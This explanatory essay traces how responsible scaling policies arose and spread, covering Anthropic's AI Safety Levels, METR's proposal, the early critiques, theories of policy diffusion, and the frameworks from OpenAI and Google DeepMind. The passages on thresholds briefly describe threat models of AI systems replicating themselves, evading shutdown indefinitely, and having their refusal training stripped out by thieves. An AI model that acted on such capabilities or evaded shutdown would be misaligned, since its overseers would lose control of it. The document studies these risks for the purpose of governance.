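# How responsible scaling policies spread among frontier AI developers

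## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what was it meant to do?

A responsible scaling policy is a public document in which a company that builds advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections those abilities would require, and what it will do if the protections are not ready. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May, the same month that sixteen companies promised such documents at a summit in Seoul. California, New York and the European Union have since put versions of this commitment into laws and official codes. Each company has its own name for its document, but the general term is "safety framework", and "RSP" refers to Anthropic's.

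Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, but it borrowed the idea. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were developing. A week later, on 26 September, ARC Evals published its own general version, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). ARC Evals became an independent non-profit called METR in December 2023.

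### If this ability, then these safeguards

Developers can predict fairly well that a model trained with more computing power will be better overall, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills it will have. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, asked an audience of governments to imagine a new model of car that might spontaneously gain the ability to fire a rocket boost. He offered the policy as a way of handling that uncertainty. A company can't write down the right precautions for every future model, but it can say in advance which discovery would oblige it to act. Under Anthropic's if-then commitment, if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

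Anthropic arranged its commitments in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. In the 2023 version they looked roughly like this:

| Level | What the model can do | Security for the stored model | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, say) | None | None |
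| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a published description of the model |
| ASL-3 | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the model; states can do so only at significant expense | Expert testers fail to extract seriously dangerous help; automated monitoring |
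| ASL-4 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, so the important step was the one to ASL-3. That step starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the system. Anthropic first took up the threat of a terrorist group or other non-state attacker getting help with a biological weapon beyond what a search engine or a textbook could provide.

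The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model. Anthropic classified a model as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not keep it below the threshold, because a thief could cheaply remove that training. Anthropic therefore counted any ability that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

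Someone then has to test whether a model has the ability. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic reasoned that a developer can usually turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one. A model that passed half the tasks crossed the warning line.

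Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power that a model of that ability would have needed without any improvements in training technique.) It planned to set the warning line a factor of six below the level it was worried about. A model that fell just short of the line at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 below that level. However, in an October 2024 entry in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

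The safeguards come in two sets because someone could misuse a model through the ordinary product, or steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy without restrictions. Anthropic therefore had to have security against theft ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and measures against misuse ready before anyone used the model, including its own staff. To test the misuse measures, world-class experts were to spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. The measures passed only if the experts failed. Anthropic noted in its announcement that this was more than a promise to run the tests. At the summit, Amodei went further than the written policy, telling the governments that a deployed ASL-3 model must never produce such information.

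If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the tests had been too cautious, it would write better ones, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security for it in place. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Most of the later argument about these policies concerns this pause commitment.

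Anthropic made all of these judgements itself. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. A designated officer reported to the board and the Trust every quarter. The policy mentioned external audits only as a suggestion for ASL-4.

METR's general proposal has the same structure. METR asked any developer five questions: which observations would show that it was unsafe to continue (limits), which protections it needed (protections), how it would detect early warning signs (evaluation), whether it was prepared to pause (response), and how outsiders could check on it (accountability). METR also took this reasoning further than Anthropic did. It thought that adequate protection for an AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research might need scientific advances whose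 timing nobody could predict, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

### What counted as a catastrophe, and what Anthropic left open

The first policy, Anthropic's, covered only catastrophic risks, which the company defined as devastation on a very large scale, roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with an AI model as the direct and necessary cause. Anthropic considered risks from people misusing a model, especially for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and from models acting autonomously against their designers' intentions. It left misinformation and bias to its other work and excluded slower social damage in which AI plays an indirect part.

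Even within that band, the policy left a good deal out. The misuse threshold lacked the pass mark and sample tasks that the autonomy threshold had. It depended on the word "substantially", and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, which abilities mattered and how much extra risk was meaningful. Anthropic had started with biology and expected to cover the other weapons and cyber attacks later.

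Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined. Under its approach of "iterative commitments", it defined the current level and the next one, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, replicate in the real world and evade shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or give a massive boost to a hostile AI programme. Security would have to make theft prohibitively expensive even for states. Anthropic was honest about how little anyone knew, but the promises that would be hardest and most expensive to keep had no content yet. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the policy two and a half years later, it described the higher levels as still "largely undefined".

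A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. METR's answer was a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if others continue without equivalent ones. The developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Under Anthropic's stricter version, the company could "envisage a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's dangerous release could not make its own model look harmless by comparison. It said in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

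### What the authors hoped for

The fullest accounts of what responsible scaling policies were meant to do date from February 2026, when Anthropic was giving up its unconditional promise to pause. They are recollections by people who had that change to defend, so it makes sense to compare them with what the same people wrote in 2023.

Anthropic listed four hopes for the policy. It would be a "forcing function" inside the company, making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It would start a "race to the top" in which other developers adopted similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. Reaching a threshold would give the company evidence to persuade other developers and governments that a danger was real. And governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for any one company to put in place alone.

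Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025, gave three goals that month. Two of them, the forcing function and shared knowledge of the risks, closely match Anthropic's. The third was to provide a testbed for regulation, since regulators would find it easier to require a precaution if many large developers had adopted it or at least agreed that it mattered. He thought the commitments could serve these goals without being ironclad. The forcing function relied on embarrassment, because a company that has publicly tied a standard to safety will work hard not to be seen falling short of it. He added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

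The sources support most of this account. Anthropic presented a race to the top as an aim from the start, using the phrase in its September 2023 announcement with the condition "if adopted as a standard across frontier labs". Amodei repeated it at the summit, where he wanted countries as well as companies to build on each other's ideas. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, went further and said that wanting all frontier developers to adopt such policies had motivated the company to publish its own. The policies were also meant as a testbed. METR used that word, and Amodei called them a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

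Evidence from the time also supports the idea that the policy acted as a forcing function. Amodei reported that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, that a co-founder had spent half of theirs, and that the security and testing teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He was a chief executive describing his own company to an audience he wanted to impress, but he did report specific demands on time and hiring.

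METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that third parties would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would eventually draw on the practices and hire the people who had carried them out. It expected regulators to ask for more than the companies had voluntarily committed to.

Two parts of the 2026 accounts match the older texts less closely. One is the expectation that governments would help with the highest levels. In its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 security, Anthropic mentioned novel research and years of planning, but not government help.

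Karnofsky is right that METR had offered developers a way out of pausing from the beginning, and Christiano wrote in 2023 that the aim was to avoid ever needing a pause. But Christiano also praised Anthropic's policy for making a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic printed its commitment to pause in bold type. Readers in 2023 had good reason to take it as a promise. Karnofsky conceded this and held Anthropic responsible for the impression. He had by then been pushing for the rewrite of the policy for about a year, so his recollection of the pause deserves somewhat less weight than the policy's original text.

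### The first dispute

The proposal met serious criticism within weeks, much of it from people who were more worried about AI than its supporters were. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had been studying how the nuclear industry handles safety, argued that it was poor risk management under a new name. Established practice begins by setting a tolerable level of risk. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs in which core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had instead set its threshold at a worrying ability, without saying how likely a catastrophe was just below that threshold or what likelihood it would accept, so outsiders could not tell whether the threshold was in the right place. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers as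 high as 5%. A poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the risk itself, but it does show how much two people could disagree about what "responsible" allowed.

He also complained that neither METR nor Anthropic had a systematic method for finding dangers nobody had thought of, although the worst nuclear accidents happened in ways the engineers had not expected. And he thought METR's competitor clause nullified the commitment, since every developer believes itself to be the responsible one and could invoke it. He gave Anthropic some credit for its weaker version of the clause.

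Another objection concerned the tests. In the discussion beneath *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a copy of METR's original post, one reader pointed out that a commitment conditional on risks really depends on which risks the company notices. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they can't establish that it is safe without a much deeper understanding of how models work.

The defenders mostly addressed a different question, whether a conditional pause was more achievable than an immediate one. Karnofsky, who disclosed at the time that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if everyone shared his view of the danger, the world would pause AI development now. But some people thought the risks far-fetched, some thought safety research would keep up, and some cared more about staying ahead of other countries. He argued that all of them could still agree that certain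 discoveries would justify stopping, so a conditional pause could win broader consent. That consent would in turn make good regulation easier to get. *RSPs are pauses done right* argued more bluntly that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas "evaluation-gated scaling" was concrete and available. Christiano guessed that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He granted that this would leave a lot of risk, and that "responsible" was perhaps the wrong word.

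Critics also doubted the political reasoning. Some cited polls in which the public seemed willing to support a strict pause. Others feared that a mild scheme written by the industry would use up the little attention governments could spare. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained in a passage quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that supporters kept confusing the one policy that existed, Anthropic's, with an ideal policy that nobody had written. This seems fair, since Christiano's tenfold figure was about the ideal policy.

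Campos had the stronger argument on the narrower question of risk management. Anthropic attached no probability of catastrophe to either ASL-2 or ASL-3. Any figure given in 2023 would arguably have been invented, and a rough threshold may be better than none, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. The defenders' claim about consent was a prediction about what other companies and governments would do, and nobody could have settled it in 2023.

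METR revised its post in response to the criticism. The original had called these policies "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. On 26 October 2023, METR replaced both phrases but kept the competitor clause. It now wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. In a footnote, it explained that readers had worried the post would be taken to mean the opposite.

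## How can one tell why a developer copied a policy?

Anthropic hoped that its rivals would copy its policy, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a similar one. The two companies may have come to believe in the idea, wanted to avoid looking careless beside Anthropic, or expected governments to ask for such a document soon. Their motive matters most when following the policy would mean delaying a profitable model.

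Social scientists call the spread of a practice from one organisation to others "diffusion", and they have long argued about its causes. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) named three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training and standards, mimetic pressure from the habit of imitating others when nobody is sure what works, and coercive pressure from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, listed learning, emulation, competition and coercion as causes. Most of their reasoning about countries also applies to companies.

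### Conviction, reputation and regulation

A developer may copy a policy out of shared conviction, meaning that it also thinks the policy is a good one. Rival developers hire from the same pool of researchers, and any of them can read METR's arguments. If several of them saw similar warning signs in their own models, and none had a good rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release, a workable rule from Anthropic would have been worth adopting on its merits. Shared conviction corresponds to what Simmons and colleagues call learning, in which an organisation changes its beliefs after encountering new evidence or a new theory, and other organisations' choices matter because they provide information. Normative pressure is similar, but members of a profession can also spread a practice because they consider it proper, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

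Simmons and colleagues would detect learning by checking whether a policy spread faster after it had visibly succeeded somewhere. Nobody could have run that check on safety frameworks in 2023, because Anthropic had not yet placed any model above ASL-2, so its policy had no record of stopping or securing anything dangerous. A rival could not have learned that the design worked, though it could have learned that the danger was real and that the design looked sensible.

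A developer under reputational pressure can adopt a policy without believing in its design. Once one well-known developer has published a framework, journalists, officials and job applicants can ask the others where theirs is, and writing a document takes little effort. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes appeared in industries that the public and the government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI companies whose own leaders talk about catastrophe plausibly fit that description. A developer can also copy a policy in good faith. Simmons and colleagues describe emulation, which is much the same as mimetic pressure, as happening when decision-makers think they are picking the best practice but can't tell whether one policy is better than another, so they follow peers and experts they respect.

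Besides embarrassment, a developer without a framework may lose staff or sales to rivals that have one, if safety-minded engineers or cautious corporate customers prefer them. Such a developer would be expected to watch its direct competitors, and it may follow them in either adopting or dropping a policy. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can hold among competing countries until one loosens its rules, after which the others give up rules they liked for fear of losing investment. METR's competitor clause allowed for the same problem.

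Regulatory anticipation is a form of coercion in which a developer adopts a policy because it expects a law. The developer may hope to prevent the law by showing that the industry is already addressing the problem. If lawmakers go ahead anyway, they may use its published framework as a template, which would benefit the developer. At the very least, it will have done some of the compliance work early.

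Developers with these different hopes would probably lobby differently. One trying to forestall a law would oppose the bill and point to its own framework as an alternative. One that wants to supply the template would back a bill resembling its own text, while one that only expects to comply would follow the draft's wording. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of conviction, though support for rules stricter than the company's own framework would be better evidence.

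### Early adopters, late adopters and paper policies

The same practice can spread for different reasons at different times. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how 167 American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. Cities adopted them quickly where state law required it. In states that left the choice to the cities, a city's own characteristics predicted early but not late adoption. They concluded that early adopters had internal problems that the reform addressed, while later ones adopted it because people had come to expect it of a proper city government.

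For AI, this suggests asking whether a developer's own situation, such as how capable its models were and what its staff worried about, explains when it published a framework. If so, the developer probably had its own reasons for publishing one.

Later research makes the inference from late adoption less secure, because a late adopter that seems to have no internal reasons may have reasons that nobody has measured. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* covered 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that features such as city size, the share of foreign-born residents and the length of officials' terms largely determined when and where reform happened. *Civil Service Adoption in America* added a cause that earlier researchers had mostly overlooked, the political influence of city employees such as firefighters.

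A developer that mainly wants legitimacy has less reason to let the policy govern its work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) used the term decoupling for when an organisation keeps the approved structure on paper while its daily work follows practical needs. They expected decoupling where outsiders find the results hard to judge and where following the rules strictly would interfere with the work. The organisation then keeps its goals vague, hides or ignores data on its performance, and turns inspection into a ritual. For example, they wrote that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

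Safety frameworks look vulnerable to decoupling, in which a company's practice departs from its stated policy, because nobody can count the catastrophes a framework prevented and applying one strictly could delay a launch. Signs of decoupling would include thresholds too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has crossed them, tests whose results never delay a release, and reviewers who see only what the company chooses to show them.

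Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought that employees often work sincerely to make things function, and that boards and government agencies often prefer not to look closely. An organisation may also lack the means to do what it has promised. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang, which found that many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. So a gap between a policy's text and a company's conduct doesn't by itself show why the company adopted the policy.

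With those cautions, the explanations lead to different expectations about what a developer would do:

| | Shared conviction | Reputational pressure | Regulatory anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest mechanisms | Normative pressure; learning | Mimetic pressure; emulation; competition for staff and customers | Coercive pressure; coercion |
| Timing | After new evidence of danger, or as its own models approach a threshold | After prominent rivals publish, or around summits and public rankings | Around bills, consultations and legal deadlines |
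| Who adopts | Developers with the strongest models and worried staff, famous or not | Well-known developers, and those with a poor safety record | Developers that a law would cover |
| Clauses copied | Costly ones, such as security and the pause commitment, adapted to its own risks | Visible ones, such as named risk levels, with vaguer versions of the costly promises | Those that lawmakers ask for, in similar words |
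| Conduct when the policy becomes costly | Keeps the promise, or gives evidence that the danger is smaller than it thought | Keeps what outsiders can see, and loosens the rest once respected rivals do | Keeps what the law requires or soon will, and drops the rest if the law stalls |

Any of the three causes could produce the adoption curve that Simmons and colleagues describe as typical, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The clauses a developer chooses to copy are more useful evidence. A developer looking for praise gains little by copying an expensive rule that few outsiders will notice, such as Anthropic's promise to budget for a pause.

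How a developer acts under pressure is probably the best clue to its motives, but even that is open to dispute. A developer that sincerely fears catastrophe might still abandon a pause if it believes a less careful rival would take the lead. Knowing whether it first tried the other remedies that METR's competitor clause required would help distinguish this from an ordinary commercial retreat.

### What happened when chemical companies wrote their own rules

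The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading trade association of the American chemical industry, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Members had to run certain programmes but set their own targets for reducing pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

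King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and measured improvement as the yearly change in the score.

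Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members, as one would expect if they were worried about the industry's reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year at the company level, which is small given that yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. King and Lenox then controlled for lasting differences between companies by comparing each one with itself over time. The estimate stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did during the period. The study therefore doesn't establish that membership slowed companies' improvement, but it gives good reason to doubt that membership sped it up.

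Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so someone looking only at members would probably have credited the programme. In the company-level figures, however, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members.

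The study has limits. Its models of relative improvement explained less than 7% of the variation. Members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The codes also covered matters that King and Lenox did not measure, such as accidents and worker safety.

King and Lenox suspected that programmes of this kind need penalties from informed outsiders. They pointed to the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which had twice shown the federal regulator its assessment of a member, which in one case led to a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved partly in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, praised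 the programme's mandatory compliance and audits but acknowledged the view that it began as a way to head off regulation. A defensive motive at the start evidently didn't prevent stricter rules later.

### Why the motive is hard to establish

Researchers can't simply repeat this study for AI, because developers don't report to anything like the Toxic Release Inventory and there are too few of them. Researchers can sometimes separate the causes when they have many countries to compare. In one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduced, developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their closest economic competitors had done so, while a shared language or colonial history made no difference, which suggested competition rather than emulation. With so few frontier developers, researchers have to argue case by case.

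The causes can also act together. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, they responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that they didn't. They were learning, but which evidence they accepted depended on what was fashionable among experts. Inside an AI company, the researchers may believe in a framework while the communications staff want the credit and the lawyers expect a law. Any one of these motives might have been enough for the company to adopt it. People who believe in the policies can also help bring about the regulation that others then anticipate, since Anthropic and METR both wanted the policies to serve as a testbed for law.

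Similar texts may have a common source. Anthropic drew on METR's work, so a later framework that resembles Anthropic's may owe its structure to METR. Two companies may also have responded separately to the same event or government request, without either copying the other. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this literature, criticizes many researchers for treating similarity as a cause of diffusion when it is a possible result. Unusual details that two policies share are better evidence of copying than sensible measures that both include. Any careful developer might decide to test for biological weapons, but would be less likely to choose the same unusual interval between tests independently.

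Finally, companies have an interest in making their reasons sound good. A company that adopted a framework to avoid embarrassment has good reason to say it acted on principle, so its announcement will sound much like one from a company that did. Claims about effort that can be checked deserve more weight, such as Amodei's account of the time and hiring that Anthropic's policy required. Admissions that hurt the speaker also deserve more weight, such as Karnofsky's concession about the pause commitment.

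## Why did OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks after Anthropic?

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that the original "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Anthropic did publish first, but other events in the same period may also have influenced the two companies.

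| Date | Event | Days after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | All three companies, with other developers, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Before |
| September 2023 | The British government asks developers for their safety policies | Exact day unclear |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP | 0 |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces a Preparedness team and plans for a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" | 37 |
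| 27 October 2023 | The British government publishes the companies' replies | 38 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | 43–44 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a beta | 90 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 241 |

OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic, so "a few months" is a fair description. Google DeepMind took almost eight months, which is longer than that phrase suggests, and by then it had both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks to respond to.

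Anthropic's claim is true only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published later, published something weaker, or published nothing if Anthropic had not released its policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but there is evidence about what the two companies were already doing, who else was asking them for a policy, and which details their frameworks shared with Anthropic's.

### Work that began before Anthropic's policy

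Four months before Anthropic published its policy, researchers from several laboratories argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding how to train and release them. Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that October that frontier developers should run such tests, and said it had already published this position. Earlier, in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI regulation* that developers assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine its behaviour, and consider the findings when deciding whether to release it. Staff from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote that paper.

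OpenAI had also worked directly with ARC Evals, the group that became METR. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave the group, then part of the Alignment Research Center, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The testers found early versions ineffective at this. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. In its October reply to the British government, OpenAI (2023) said that the board already had some of the features people associated with responsible scaling policies, but conceded that the board considered only whether to deploy a model, not whether to train it.

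The people involved had plenty of contact with each other. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and in 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. That October, Karnofsky wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore have heard the proposal from METR's side as well as from Anthropic's announcement.

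This is good evidence that safety staff at both companies wanted dangerous-capability testing before Anthropic published anything. It is weaker evidence about the companies themselves, since researchers can sign a paper without binding their employer. The Deployment Safety Board did constrain releases, but OpenAI did not disclose the board's threshold. Anthropic's new step was to publish its threshold and promise to stop if it was not ready. Nothing in the earlier work shows that OpenAI or Google was about to do the same.

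### A request from the British government

The July commitments to the White House gave the companies a first reason to show governments some progress. The British government gave them a deadline by asking several developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", which was the same idea as a responsible scaling policy. The paper described it as a framework for managing risk as companies scale up their systems and for preparing for dangers before they occur.

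Google DeepMind dated the request only to September, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had been working on its policy for months, so the request probably didn't prompt it. For the other companies, the request could have been an independent cause. It could also have passed on an idea that officials had picked up from Anthropic or METR, since they wrote the accompanying guidance, also called *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, with help from companies, academics and civil society. In that case, Anthropic's influence on its rivals would have been partly indirect.

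The request had no legal force. In its press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government called its guidance a point of reference and said no one had to enact it. But the companies knew that readers could compare their answers side by side, so their answers could affect their reputations.

OpenAI announced a policy that it had not yet written, and linked the announcement to both the July commitments and the summit. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a new team under Aleksander Madry, whose duties included developing and maintaining this Risk-Informed Development Policy.

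Google DeepMind was less far along, but it described a scheme in some detail. A cross-company team was exploring a range of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Before training a model, staff would assign it to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that it was not performing much better than expected. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category, and an expert committee would have to review any request to relax them. The company thought current models were unlikely to need any of these measures. Google DeepMind described this scheme only 38 days after Anthropic published its policy, so the work plausibly began before that policy came out, though the company gave no start date.

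Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent their policies to the British government at its request. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed frameworks before signing the Seoul commitments. The other four companies had answered the same request and could read Anthropic's policy, so neither the request nor Anthropic's example was enough by itself to produce a detailed framework.

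OpenAI and Google DeepMind were training some of the strongest models and had teams working on catastrophic risk. Like the early adopters in Tolbert and Zucker's study of American cities, they had internal reasons to act. But the comparison involves only a handful of companies, which also differed in other ways. Microsoft, for instance, relied on OpenAI's models and already shared a safety board with it.

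### OpenAI's scorecard

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. In the CBRN category, a model counted as medium risk if it gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, and high risk if it gave such help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. It counted as critical risk if it could help anyone create a known threat, or help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents.

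OpenAI would score each model twice. The first score would come from testing versions without safeguards, including versions trained for the misuse being tested, and would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. The second would come from testing the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release the model only if this second score was medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if the score was high or below. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a stricter rule than Anthropic's, which required tests after a fourfold increase.

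The two companies' conditions for stopping also differed. Anthropic had listed specific safeguards that it needed to have ready before proceeding. OpenAI mostly considered how much risk remained after the safeguards it had chosen, which could include releasing a model only to trusted users. This gave OpenAI more freedom in how to meet the standard but made the result depend more on its own scoring. Even if a model was rated critical, OpenAI could continue work that made it safer. It described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

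On the day OpenAI published the beta, the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* called it a good day for AI safety. An edit the next day praised the structure but warned that the thresholds might be far too high, since a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the critical level in any category. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

The Preparedness team would run the tests and report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. The group would make recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he chose, could decide with or without them. The board of directors would receive the reports and could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its scores, either on a schedule set by the advisory group or at the request of management or the board.

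The board's role attracted attention because the board had just dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he had returned within days. Inquirer's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* cited American media accounts that board members had criticised Altman for favouring faster development even when this meant sidestepping questions about risk. After this crisis, OpenAI had an obvious reason to show that its board could overrule him on safety.

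However, OpenAI had announced its policy three weeks before the crisis, so the crisis can't explain why it decided to write one. At most, the crisis influenced the timing or the clause about the board. That clause wasn't entirely new, because Anthropic had already promised to share its test results with its board and to seek the board's approval for changes to its policy, as a reader noted in the discussion of *OpenAI preparedness framework* on another forum.

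Madry gave a different account of why the framework existed. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk on 9 December, nine days before OpenAI published the framework, Madry (2023) told researchers that his field had little science and that the company needed to know whether a risk was real. He said it especially needed a sound basis for saying that a risk was *not* real yet. He also argued that security had to improve before a model became dangerous, because a company that waited until it discovered the danger might act too late. He said the whole company had helped shape the document. When someone objected that an advisory group of only OpenAI employees would be biased, he agreed that groupthink was a concern and said the company also sought outside advice.

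This is an argument from conviction, and OpenAI did turn it into specific limits on what it could release. But Madry was also presenting the work to politicians. Three days before that talk, he had described OpenAI's approach to catastrophic risk to a US Senate forum on AI, in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). In the framework itself, OpenAI called it another way of meeting its July commitments. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) again reported the framework to governments as progress on the company's promises at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI may well have believed in the policy and also wanted something to show officials.

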